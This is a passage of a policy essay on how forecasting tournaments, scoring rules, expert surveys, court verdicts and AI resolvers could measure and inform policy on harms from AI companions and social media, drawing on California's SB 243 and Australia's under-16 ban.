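Sempere (2022), in *Better scoring rules*, objects that reciprocal scoring resembles a Keynesian beauty contest. The economist John Maynard Keynes compared investors to newspaper readers who win a prize by picking the faces that other readers will pick, regardless of their own preferences. Sempere argues that forecasters likewise have an incentive to predict which opinion will become mainstream among them.

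Both groups might overestimate AI harms, since behavioral scientists have predicted effects on people's behavior more than twice as large as those experiments later found. Suppose AI companions actually raise loneliness by 0.02 SD, but the median forecast in both groups is 0.10. Scored against that median, a forecaster who correctly says 0.02 gets a squared error of 0.0064, while one who says 0.10 gets zero. The organizer would pay people for the wrong forecast and couldn't discover the mistake, because there would be no outcome to check it against.

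Peer comparison may be more useful for judging forecasters than for settling questions. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* presents it as another way to measure skill, since chance affects which events happen and adds noise to scores based on outcomes. An organizer could use questions that do resolve to check whether forecasters who score well against their peers also predict outcomes accurately. That would help in choosing a panel for questions that no outcome settles, but it wouldn't show whether the panel was right about them.

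### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

In 2004, Dražen Prelec, a professor at MIT, proposed a method called the Bayesian truth serum. It asks people for their own opinion and for a prediction of how everyone else will answer. Someone who gives answer k gets this score:

ln(x_k ÷ y_k) + α × Σ_j x_j × ln(p_j ÷ x_j)

Here x_k is the share of people who gave answer k, and y_k is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. (The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product.) The first part of the score is positive if the answer is more common than people predicted. In the second part, p_j is the person's own prediction of x_j, and the sum runs over all possible answers. This part is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other. The organizer picks a positive number α that sets how much the predictions count.

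Suppose an organizer asks a large group of experts whether AI has made people lonelier. Everyone starts out thinking it equally likely that 60% or 20% of experts privately believe it has. An expert who believes it treats their own belief as a hint that the belief is common. By Bayes's rule, the chance of the 60% case rises to 75%, so this expert predicts that 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20%, or 50%, will say yes. An expert who doesn't believe it gives the 60% case a one-in-three chance and predicts that 33% will say yes.

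If the true share is 60%, everyone is honest and α is 1, they get these scores:

| Expert's opinion | Predicted share of "yes" | Score for the answer | Score for the prediction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (60% of experts) | 50% | ln(0.60 ÷ 0.425) = 0.34 | −0.02 | 0.32 |
| No (40% of experts) | 33% | ln(0.40 ÷ 0.561) = −0.34 | −0.15 | −0.49 |

When they answer, the experts don't know which case is true. An expert who privately believes "yes" can expect an average answer score of 0.11 for saying "yes" and −0.19 for saying "no". One who believes "no" can expect 0.05 for saying "no" and −0.28 for saying "yes". Both can expect a higher score for answering honestly because people who hold an opinion expect it to be more common than other people do. Each expert therefore expects their own opinion to turn out more common than the group as a whole predicts.

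This guarantee depends on several assumptions. The panel must be large enough that no single answer changes the averages much. Everyone must start with the same beliefs about how opinions might be distributed and update them by Bayes's rule. People who hold the same opinion must draw the same conclusion from it, and each must expect the others to answer honestly. AI researchers and psychologists probably don't start with the same beliefs about what experts think of AI and loneliness, so the guarantee may not hold for a panel that includes both.

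Few respondents would work through the formula, so the organizer would probably tell them that honest answers score best and hope they believe it. Karger and colleagues cite research in which the method made people more honest in online surveys. Researchers have devised over 25 mechanisms for getting honest answers when nobody can check them, but the evidence that these mechanisms work is limited and mostly weak.

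Even if everyone is honest, "yes" wins in the example because more experts believed it than people expected. It would win by the same margin if those experts had all relied on the same flawed study.

Prelec and two colleagues later tried to identify correct answers by looking for those that were more common than people predicted. Many people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and expect others to think so too. People who know it is Harrisburg expect to be outnumbered. The correct answer therefore gets more votes than people predict, and the method can identify it even when most people are wrong. This works because some people know the answer and know that others don't. As far as anyone can tell, no minority of experts already knows how much AI has affected loneliness.

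### When experts negotiate a statement

An organizer could bring experts together and ask them to agree on an answer, instead of rewarding them for the answers they give. After Babel's *New Study Finds Most Experts Share Concerns About the Effects of Smartphones* describes a large attempt to do this for social media. The researchers took 26 claims from Jonathan Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation*. The article's two writers helped refine the wording of the claims and took part in the study, so they are hardly neutral, but they describe the procedure in detail.

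In the first survey, 137 experts rated at least one claim as "probably true" or "probably false", or said they didn't know. The researchers then drafted a statement of three to five paragraphs for each claim, asked the experts how accurate it was and what they would change, and revised it. They repeated this until every respondent called the statement at least somewhat accurate or it had gone through three rounds.

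Disagreement mostly made the statements more cautious. In the first survey, two-thirds of the experts thought it was probably true that heavy use of smartphones and social media can cause social deprivation, such as isolation, and 17% thought it was probably false. The revised statement said only that the strength and even the direction of any causal relationship probably depend on individual and social factors. After Babel points out that the same is true of most interesting outcomes in the social sciences.

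The experts did agree almost unanimously on some more substantive points. For example, 97.6% accepted that there is evidence that heavy use can cause some sleep problems. But this doesn't mean there is a 97.6% chance that phones harmed any particular child's sleep, or that the average effect is large. The claim would be true even if heavy use kept only one teenager in a thousand awake. Many of the experts had presumably read the same studies, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than 137 independent findings would be.

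The first survey is more useful for a tournament than the final statements. An organizer could fix the wording of a claim about AI and isolation, ask forecasters what percentage of a defined group of experts will call it probably true in 2030, and score them on the result. If the experts could edit the claim before voting, forecasters would have to predict the edits too. A vote on a fixed claim would still depend heavily on who took part. The study team invited prominent experts, who recommended others, and more people found the survey through academic forums. Fewer than half of the 288 researchers who received the survey rated any claims.

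The survey did help settle a question about what experts believe. Some researchers had written that most scholars agreed that concerns about social media use in general were unwarranted. But for each of the survey's 26 claims, more experts called it probably true than probably false, and at most 21% called it probably false. Even with an unrepresentative sample, these results are hard to reconcile with a consensus that social media is harmless. They are much weaker evidence about whether it is harmful.

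### What did the KGM verdict decide?

A jury has to reach a decision even when the experts disagree. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman known as K.G.M., and found that their negligence was a substantial factor in harming her. She had also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled before trial.

After Babel explains that jurors in a civil trial decide which side is probably right, while jurors in a criminal trial need proof beyond a reasonable doubt. In California, a civil verdict requires only nine of the twelve jurors to agree. To count as a substantial factor, a cause has to be more than trivial, but it doesn't have to be the only cause of the harm.

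The verdict would resolve a question about whether the jury would hold Meta liable, as long as the organizer had specified how to score the question if the verdict was overturned on appeal. A question about TikTok's liability would have been harder to resolve, because TikTok settled and a settlement doesn't show what a jury would have decided. The organizer would have had to specify in advance whether a settlement would resolve the question as "no" or annul it.

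The verdict doesn't show how social media affects the average teenager or how much of the decline in teenagers' mental health it caused. The jury considered one person's history, and lawyers don't choose their clients at random. A platform could seriously harm K.G.M. and still be good for most of its users.

A product could also harm many people without any of them being able to win in court. Suppose 10% of teenagers who stay off a platform become depressed, compared with 15% of those who use it, and the platform causes the whole difference. Out of a million users, 150,000 become depressed, including 50,000 who would not have without the platform. The chance that the platform made the difference for any one depressed user is one in three. Jurors who knew nothing else about the plaintiffs should side with the company in all 150,000 cases, even though it harmed 50,000 people. Real jurors hear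 much more about each plaintiff, which can push the probability above or below one-half.

Likewise, a verdict against an AI companion company could help resolve a question about lawsuits, but it would be a poor measure of loneliness. Trials can produce new evidence, however, because lawyers can obtain internal documents and question executives under oath. Forecasters might learn more from a company's unpublished research on whether its chatbot isolates people than from the verdict.

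### Can AI decide the answer?

AI systems could take over much of the work of writing and resolving questions. Bosse and colleagues had AI agents draft 14,073 questions. Other agents checked whether each one was interesting, unambiguous and possible to resolve automatically. Only 1,499 remained after these checks and the removal of duplicates.

Bosse and colleagues resolved the questions in January 2026 using three agents based on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. When the three disagreed, another agent, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, gave its own answer. An experienced human forecaster then checked 100 of the questions, spending an average of 13 minutes on each. From this sample, they estimate that about 96% of the questions were well formed and that the AI resolved about 95% correctly.

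The human found four errors among the 100 resolutions. Two were wrong yes-or-no answers. In the other two, the AI answered questions it should have annulled because the required data didn't exist. Only three questions in the sample needed annulment, and the AI missed two of them. Without the Claude agent, the AI would not have annulled any of the 1,499 questions. The Gemini agents tended to accept snippets from search results without checking whether the resolution criteria allowed the source.

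This weakness is worrying for questions about diffuse harms, which often lack a valid source. If an organizer wrote 100 such questions, 30 had no valid answer, and the AI again missed two-thirds of those, it would invent 20 answers. That rate comes from only three cases, far too few for a reliable estimate, and newer models would probably do better. But the 95% figure comes from questions that other agents had already selected as easy to resolve, so we shouldn't apply it to a question like "Has AI made people lonelier?"

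An AI resolver is more useful when the question names a future study. It could check every week whether the researchers have published, find the right estimate and compare it with the criteria. If it instead summarized existing research on AI and loneliness and gave its own judgment, that would be one more opinion based on the same studies the human experts had read.

### Honest beliefs and new evidence

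Reciprocal scoring and the Bayesian truth serum give people a reason to report their honest beliefs, if the methods' assumptions about the other participants hold. LEAP gives forecasters a reason to predict the vote honestly, but its rules don't reward the voters for accuracy. The experts who negotiated statements about social media weren't scored, but they had to explain their objections to colleagues who disagreed.

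None of these methods measures anyone's loneliness. They can combine evidence scattered among many people, which is valuable if one expert has read a study the others missed. But if no one has done the study, a better scoring formula can't replace it. Lawsuits sometimes uncover new facts, and AI agents can find published ones faster than people can, but it still takes surveys and experiments to learn how many people AI has harmed and by how much.

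An organizer could combine the two approaches. Suppose forecasters predict how each of 20 AI products affects loneliness, and the organizer can afford two randomized trials. If the organizer picks the two products at random after the forecasts are in, and scores everyone on those trials with a proper scoring rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe about all 20. The trials would also help show whether the panel was overestimating the effects. If both measured effects were about half the median forecast, the organizer would have reason to lower the other 18 forecasts, though two trials wouldn't be enough to say by how much.

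This wouldn't work for the effect of AI on a whole society, because no trial can remove AI from a country for ten years. For that question, an organizer can use reciprocal scoring to collect careful estimates, and should publish them as the beliefs of skilled forecasters.

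## How could forecasts better inform AI policy on these harms?

Suppose a state legislature has to decide whether to bar minors from companion chatbots. Lawmakers need to know how likely the chatbots are to harm minors, how much of that harm a ban would prevent, and what downsides the ban would have. They can't decide how to vote from a forecast that 30% of adults will use AI for companionship daily in 2040.

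### When does a forecast change a decision?

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a ban on companion chatbots for minors would prevent harm worth $500 million a year if the chatbots harm minors, and nothing if they don't. Either way, the ban would cost $100 million a year, including age checks and the loss to teenagers who find the chatbots helpful. The ban is worth its cost if the probability that the chatbots are harmful is above 20%, because 20% of $500 million is $100 million.

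Lawmakers who think the probability is 30% should pass the ban, because its expected net benefit is 0.3 × 500 − 100, or $50 million a year. If they know that a forecasting panel would answer either 25% or 35%, they shouldn't pay for its forecast, however accurate the panel is, because they would pass the ban in both cases.

A forecast that might be either 10% or 40% is worth more, because lawmakers would drop the ban at 10%. If their current estimate is 30%, there should be a two-in-three chance that the forecast is 40%, since the two possible forecasts then average 30%. The ban is worth $100 million a year at 40%, and lawmakers would gain nothing at 10% because they would not impose it. The average gain is about $67 million a year, compared with $50 million without the forecast, so the forecast is worth up to about $17 million a year.

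The threshold also depends on the size of the harm, which forecasters of experiments have often overestimated by a factor of two or more. If the ban would prevent only $250 million of harm, the threshold rises to 40%, and lawmakers who think the harm is 30% likely should vote no. So organizers should ask how large the harm would be as well as how likely it is. Lawmakers, not forecasters, have to decide how much privacy adults should give up in age checks to spare some teenagers from loneliness.

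In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which requires companion chatbot companies to remind minors to take breaks and to have a protocol for users who mention suicide. He vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. A California Legislature analysis quotes the veto message, in which Newsom supported the bill's goal but objected to "such broad restrictions" on conversational AI. If that objection was decisive, a forecast of how companies would respond might have been more likely to change the outcome than a better forecast of harm to minors. It could have estimated the chance that companies would ban minors entirely instead of making their products safer.

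Lawmakers might use forecasts as an excuse to wait. In the example, waiting a year for the forecast costs $50 million in expected benefits and gains about $17 million in each later year, so it takes three more years to break even. The state would do better to pass the ban now and reconsider it when the forecast arrives, because it would also get the first year's benefits.

This works only if lawmakers are willing to repeal a ban that turns out to be unnecessary. It also assumes evidence keeps coming in, but a ban that works leaves researchers with few young users to study. The state could start the ban in a random half of its counties, which would preserve a comparison group but leave the other half unprotected for a while.

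### Question sets

The question "Are companion chatbots isolating teenagers?" is too broad to score, but an organizer can write a question set, which is several narrow questions that together inform the broad one. In *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock recommended that policymakers imagine several possible futures and then ask forecasters clusters of short-term questions. The answers would gradually show which future was becoming more likely.

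The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, tried something similar on Foretell, its crowd forecasting platform. Its *Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement* (2021) describes how the center broke a broad question about the future relationship between the US Defense Department and Silicon Valley into measurable parts, then used the crowd's forecasts to help settle disagreements among experts. Experts may disagree about what will happen or about what the same events would mean, and a crowd forecast can narrow only the first kind of disagreement.

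To use a question set, lawmakers need to know how much each answer should change their minds. Suppose they think there is a 30% chance that companion chatbots are isolating teenagers. They could ask experts how likely each of three results would be if that were true, and how likely if it were false. Once the results are known, Bayes's rule gives the new probability.

| Possible result | Chance if chatbots isolate teenagers | Chance if they don't | New probability if it happens | New probability if it doesn't |
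|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large trial finds that giving up companions reduces teenagers' loneliness by at least 0.1 SD | 60% | 15% | 63% | 17% |
| Teenagers spend less time with friends than they do now | 65% | 50% | 36% | 23% |
| At least 20% of teenagers use companions daily | 60% | 50% | 34% | 26% |

Only the trial can take lawmakers below the 20% threshold by itself, so if they can fund only one source of evidence, they should probably choose the trial. The question about daily use is the easiest of the three to ask and the closest to what LEAP has asked about adults, but the answer would hardly affect the decision.

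Combining answers can count the same evidence twice. Suppose teenagers don't spend less time with friends and few use companions daily. Multiplying the evidence as if these results were independent gives a probability of 19%, just below the threshold, so lawmakers could drop the ban. But if the two results usually go together, the second adds little, and the probability should stay closer to 23%. Experts' estimates of these chances are also guesses, so the organizer should collect them before the results come in and check whether different guesses would change the decision.

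### Three draft questions

The questions below cover isolation, dependence and lost skills. Two use existing surveys, and the other would need a new one.

| | Isolation | Dependence | Lost skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | US 12th graders | Americans aged 13 to 17 | US eighth graders |
| Measure | Share who get together informally with friends at least once a week | Share who say that in the past year they tried and failed to use chatbots less, and that chatbots harmed their sleep, schoolwork or relationships | Share who score below the "Basic" level in reading |
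| Source | Monitoring the Future, spring 2030 | A new survey of 2,000 teenagers drawn at random, October 2028 | National Assessment of Educational Progress, 2028 |
| Threshold for "yes" | At least 5 percentage points lower than in 2026 | At least 5% | At least 36% |
| Closing date | 31 December 2031 | 31 March 2029 | 31 December 2029 |
| Fallback | Use the 2029 survey; annul if the question's wording has changed | Extend the survey by three months; annul if fewer than 1,000 teenagers answer | Use the 2030 test and close two years later; annul if the definition of "Basic" has changed |

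On isolation, a "yes" would mean that many more teenagers rarely see their friends. It wouldn't show that AI was responsible, or that these teenagers were lonely, since some might be talking to friends online. The answer could also be "no" despite serious harm to a minority. If 10% of students used AI companions every day and the share of them who saw friends weekly fell by 20 points, the share among all students would fall by only 2 points.

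The dependence question is about harm because reliance alone is a poor guide to it. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), Nguyen, Li and colleagues studied 114 conversations with Character.AI or Replika, donated by 110 adults. They found at least one behavior related to emotional overreliance, such as leaving important decisions to the AI, in 63.2% of the conversations, and observable harm to the user or the user's relationships in 10.5%. A question about reliance could therefore make the problem look six times as common as a question about harm would. The donors were volunteers, so neither figure applies to users in general.

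A "yes" resolution would show that a substantial number of teenagers believe they have a problem. Some of them could be wrong about the cause of their bad sleep, and the question would miss dependent teenagers who have never tried to stop. If 3% of respondents answered both parts at random, a quarter of them would say yes to both, adding about 0.75 percentage points to the result. With 2,000 respondents, the margin of error near the threshold is about one point, so the organizer should also ask for percentiles and reward forecasters for being close.

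Eighth graders take the reading test under supervision, without a chatbot. In 2024, 33% of them scored below "Basic". If that share rose to 36%, lawmakers would know that unaided reading had got worse, but it was already getting worse before ChatGPT came out. The test also doesn't cover writing or making decisions. This forecasting question is more relevant to decisions about AI in schools than to decisions about companion chatbots.

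### Forecasting the results of Australia's law

These questions would take two to five years to resolve. Forecasters can get feedback sooner by predicting the results of studies already under way. Some are registered trials, such as the Bradford trial restricting pupils' social media use. Others study the effects of a new law, and Australia probably offers the largest opportunity of this kind.

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required certain social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts. eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, surveyed 4,121 children aged 10 to 16, along with a parent of each, shortly before or around the time the rule took effect. It surveyed a smaller group after three months and scheduled more surveys after six, 12 and 24 months.

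According to eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), the share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1% in the first three months of Australia's under-16 social media ban. The share who had used such a platform in the past four weeks fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. Sleep quality, self-esteem, distress and well-being didn't change. *Australia's Under-16 Social Media Ban Shows Limited Early Impact* (Pandey) describes a separate *British Medical Journal* study of 408 adolescents, in which more than 85% of those under 16 were still using social media.

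A forecast of no change in well-being would have scored well, but this doesn't show that social media is harmless. Half of the children who still had accounts told eSafety that a platform hadn't yet asked them to verify their age. If losing an account improved a child's well-being by 0.1 SD and a tenth of all children lost one, the average would rise by 0.01 SD. With 803 children and its strict threshold for significance, eSafety could reliably detect only changes of about 0.09 SD or more, assuming a correlation of 0.7 between a child's scores in the two waves. An organizer should therefore ask forecasters separately how many children will lose their accounts and how much those children will benefit. The second answer will still be uncertain, because children who lose their accounts may differ from those who keep them.

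More children expected the rule to affect them, for better or worse, than later reported an effect. Before it took effect, 43.8% expected a negative effect, 19.3% a positive one and 29% none. Three months later, 19.9% reported a negative effect, 11.5% a positive one and 65.4% none. Their predictions might have been more accurate if the platforms had enforced the rule, so they may have misjudged how well the companies would enforce it rather than how it would affect them if enforced.

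The later waves are better targets for tournaments than the three-month one. At three months, children reported doing more homework, but eSafety notes that it had collected the earlier answers near the end of the school year and the start of the summer holidays. The 12- and 24-month waves take place in November and December, like the original survey, so seasonal differences should affect the comparison less.

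Forecasts of the 24-month results could be especially useful to the government. The law requires an independent review within two years of the rule's start, by December 2027. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age Evaluation* (2026) says the final report should come out in early 2028, so the reviewers may have to start work without it. In mid-2027, a panel could give them a range for each main result, and anyone could check the forecasts a few months later.

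The resolution criteria can be precise, because eSafety has posted its study design and survey instruments online and plans to register its analyses in advance. The criteria should also cover the possibility that a court strikes down the rule. EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* reported in October that legal challenges were due for hearings in November 2026.

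Even a perfect forecast of the evaluation's results would leave much unknown. eSafety expects about half of participants to drop out at each wave, leaving 450 to 560 pairs at the end. If the children's ages are evenly spread, about four-sevenths of them will still be under 16. With a group that small, researchers could reliably detect only changes of about 0.15 SD or larger. The rule also applies nationwide, as Britain's planned ban would, so researchers have no comparison group.

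### What data could policymakers create?

Lawmakers can require companies to report numbers that forecasters can predict. For example, California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year, starting on 1 July 2027, how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. Operators must also describe their protocols for responding to suicidal thoughts. The office must post data from the reports on its website.

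Forecasters could predict the number of referrals, and the question would resolve within months. But the law limits the reports to the listed information, which doesn't include the number of users. Suppose one company has ten million users and reports 10,000 referrals, while another has one million users and reports 5,000. The second company's referral rate is five times the first's, but nobody could tell from the reports. A rise in referrals could mean that users are in more distress, that the company has more users, or that it has got better at noticing distress.

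The law's reports also leave out loneliness, time spent and failed attempts to stop. This illustrates a broader objection to forecasting, that it could favor harms that are easy to count. Chalkidis and Søgaard argue that AI researchers and companies already neglect lost skills and addiction, partly because these are less tangible than harms such as violent content. In a keyword search of about 18,000 articles from leading AI conferences in 2025, they found only ten on harms to thinking and mental health, and none on deskilling.

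A tournament can help by revealing which harms nobody measures. If an organizer can't find data to resolve a question about dependence on AI, a legislature can fund its collection. Until then, forecasters can give a wide range instead of leaving the harm out. This only partly solves the problem, because an official who has to defend a budget will find it easier to cite 15,000 crisis referrals than a panel's guess that dependence affects between 1% and 12% of teenagers.

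California could measure heavy use better at little cost. SB 243 already requires companies to send users they know to be minors a break reminder at least every three hours during a continuing conversation. Lawmakers could amend the reporting rules so that companies also report how many minors received a reminder and how many used the product at all. In September 2026, Newsom signed a set of bills that includes limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026). If those limits make three-hour conversations rare, the state could count the minors who reach the limit instead.

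Companies can also look for signs of reliance in conversations. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was at least 1.2 million people. A forecaster could predict next year's figure, but OpenAI chose the definition of heightened attachment and could change it.

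When regulators care about a number, companies have a reason to improve it without improving the product. A company could describe its companion chatbot as a wellness coach, or count a conversation about a breakup as "advice" rather than emotional support. SB 243 makes the first tactic harder because its definition covers systems that can meet a user's social needs, whatever the company calls them. But it exempts some bots, such as those that companies use only for customer service or productivity, so companies will have some reason to argue that their products are exempt.

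Regulators could have an independent auditor apply the same definitions to a random sample of each company's conversations, with privacy safeguards. Nguyen and colleagues found that freely available AI models satisfactorily detected 12 of the 14 overreliance behaviors they studied in at least one setup. Such an audit would make relabeling harder, but a company could still train its chatbot to steer users away from phrases the auditor's model detects, without making users any less dependent. Regulators would need to compare the audits with user surveys, which companies can't edit.

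Testing chatbots directly would give even faster results. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues ran ten leading AI models through 48,540 conversations with simulated teenagers and adults. The models avoided harmful behavior in only 53.1% of the relevant evaluations. An organizer could ask forecasters how the next model will score and resolve the question within weeks of its release. However, the users were simulated and an AI judge did the scoring, though most experts agreed with it in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. Before relying on such scores, lawmakers should want evidence from trials that chatbots with better scores leave users less lonely.

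Governments could build a long record that doesn't depend on companies by adding questions about chatbots to surveys they already run. The CDC, which asks high school students about sadness in its Youth Risk Behavior Survey, could also ask how often they talk to a chatbot for company and whether they have tried to stop. A legislature could fund these questions for ten years with the same wording, which would avoid the conflicts between polls that make LEAP's companionship question hard to resolve. Researchers could then see whether sadness rose faster among heavy users, though not whether chatbots caused the difference.

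Governments could also require regular tests of skills without AI. For example, hospitals that use AI for colonoscopy could switch it off for a randomly chosen 5% of procedures. To reliably detect a six-percentage-point fall in the unaided detection rate, like the one in the Polish study, researchers would need about 820 unaided procedures in each period. Eight or nine hospitals that each perform 2,000 procedures a year could provide that many in a year.

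Switching AI off for 5% of procedures would put some patients at greater risk of a missed growth. If AI helped as much as in the Danish trial, the overall detection rate would fall from 59.1% to about 58.5%. An ethics board might reasonably refuse to allow this. Testing doctors on recorded videos would avoid the risk, but it would measure how well they spot growths on a screen, not how well they search for them. The problem is smaller for schools because a state that buys AI tutors could require a short supervised test without them each year.

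### Have governments acted on crowd forecasts?

Governments have run crowd forecasting projects for over twenty years, but they have been better at producing accurate forecasts than at using them. In 2003, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, planned a market for bets on political events in the Middle East. Two senators denounced it as betting on terrorism, and the Pentagon cancelled it the next day.

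US intelligence agencies ran an internal prediction market from 2010 to 2020. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner compared it with ordinary intelligence reports in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (2018), and found the market more accurate. The comparison wasn't entirely fair to the reports, because they rarely gave probabilities and readers had to infer them from the wording. The agencies closed the market two years after the study, despite good evidence of its accuracy.

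The British government opened a similar platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in 2020. Within about a year, roughly 1,300 people from 41 government departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts, according to *The Economist*. In the United States, Foretell moved from Georgetown to a University of Maryland laboratory that works with the intelligence agencies, and later to RAND, a research organization that advises the government. These projects have given officials practice in thinking in probabilities, but published cases in which a crowd forecast changed a particular decision are hard to find.

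Health departments have had more practical uses for forecasts. During the pandemic, Virginia's health department worked with Metaculus and modelers at the University of Virginia on a public tournament to forecast quantities such as Covid cases, hospital admissions and vaccinations in the state. A department can act on these forecasts by arranging beds or ordering doses, and it learns within weeks whether they were right. No health department has a comparable plan for responding to a forecast that loneliness will rise by 0.05 standard deviations.

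A government could give forecasts a clearer role by announcing in advance how it will respond to them. For example, a state could promise to fund a randomized trial of companion chatbots if a panel gives at least a 20% chance that they make teenagers lonelier by 0.1 standard deviations or more. The trial's result would resolve the panel's question, and anyone could check whether the state had kept its promise. The promise would also give chatbot companies a reason to influence the panel, so the organizer should choose the panelists and publish their conflicts of interest. A 20% threshold is safer for a study than for a ban, because an unnecessary study does much less damage.

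### When a forecast changes the outcome

Suppose a panel predicts that 8% of teenagers will be dependent on chatbots by 2029. Lawmakers respond by restricting the chatbots, and the figure turns out to be 4%. The panel gets a bad score and critics call it alarmist, although its warning may have kept the figure low.

The opposite mistake, which is harder to notice, is to relax because of a forecast that is low only because forecasters expected lawmakers to act. Say forecasters believe that dependence will reach 8% if lawmakers do nothing and 4% if they act, and that lawmakers have a 75% chance of acting. The best forecast is then 0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 8%, or 5%. If lawmakers read this as a sign that the problem is small and decide not to act, dependence will reach 8%.

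An organizer can reduce both problems by asking for two conditional forecasts, one assuming that the state passes a restriction by a certain date and one assuming that it doesn't. Lawmakers would then see both of the panel's numbers, 4% and 8%, before they vote. The organizer would annul the question whose condition wasn't met, so the panel wouldn't lose points for influencing the vote.

But the annulled forecast is the one lawmakers most need to check. If they pass the restriction and dependence turns out to be 4%, nobody learns whether it would have reached 8% without the restriction. As with other conditional forecasts, the gap between the two forecasts may not equal the law's effect. Introducing the law in randomly chosen counties first would help with both problems, but parents in the other counties might reasonably ask why their children have to wait, especially if the forecast was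 alarming.
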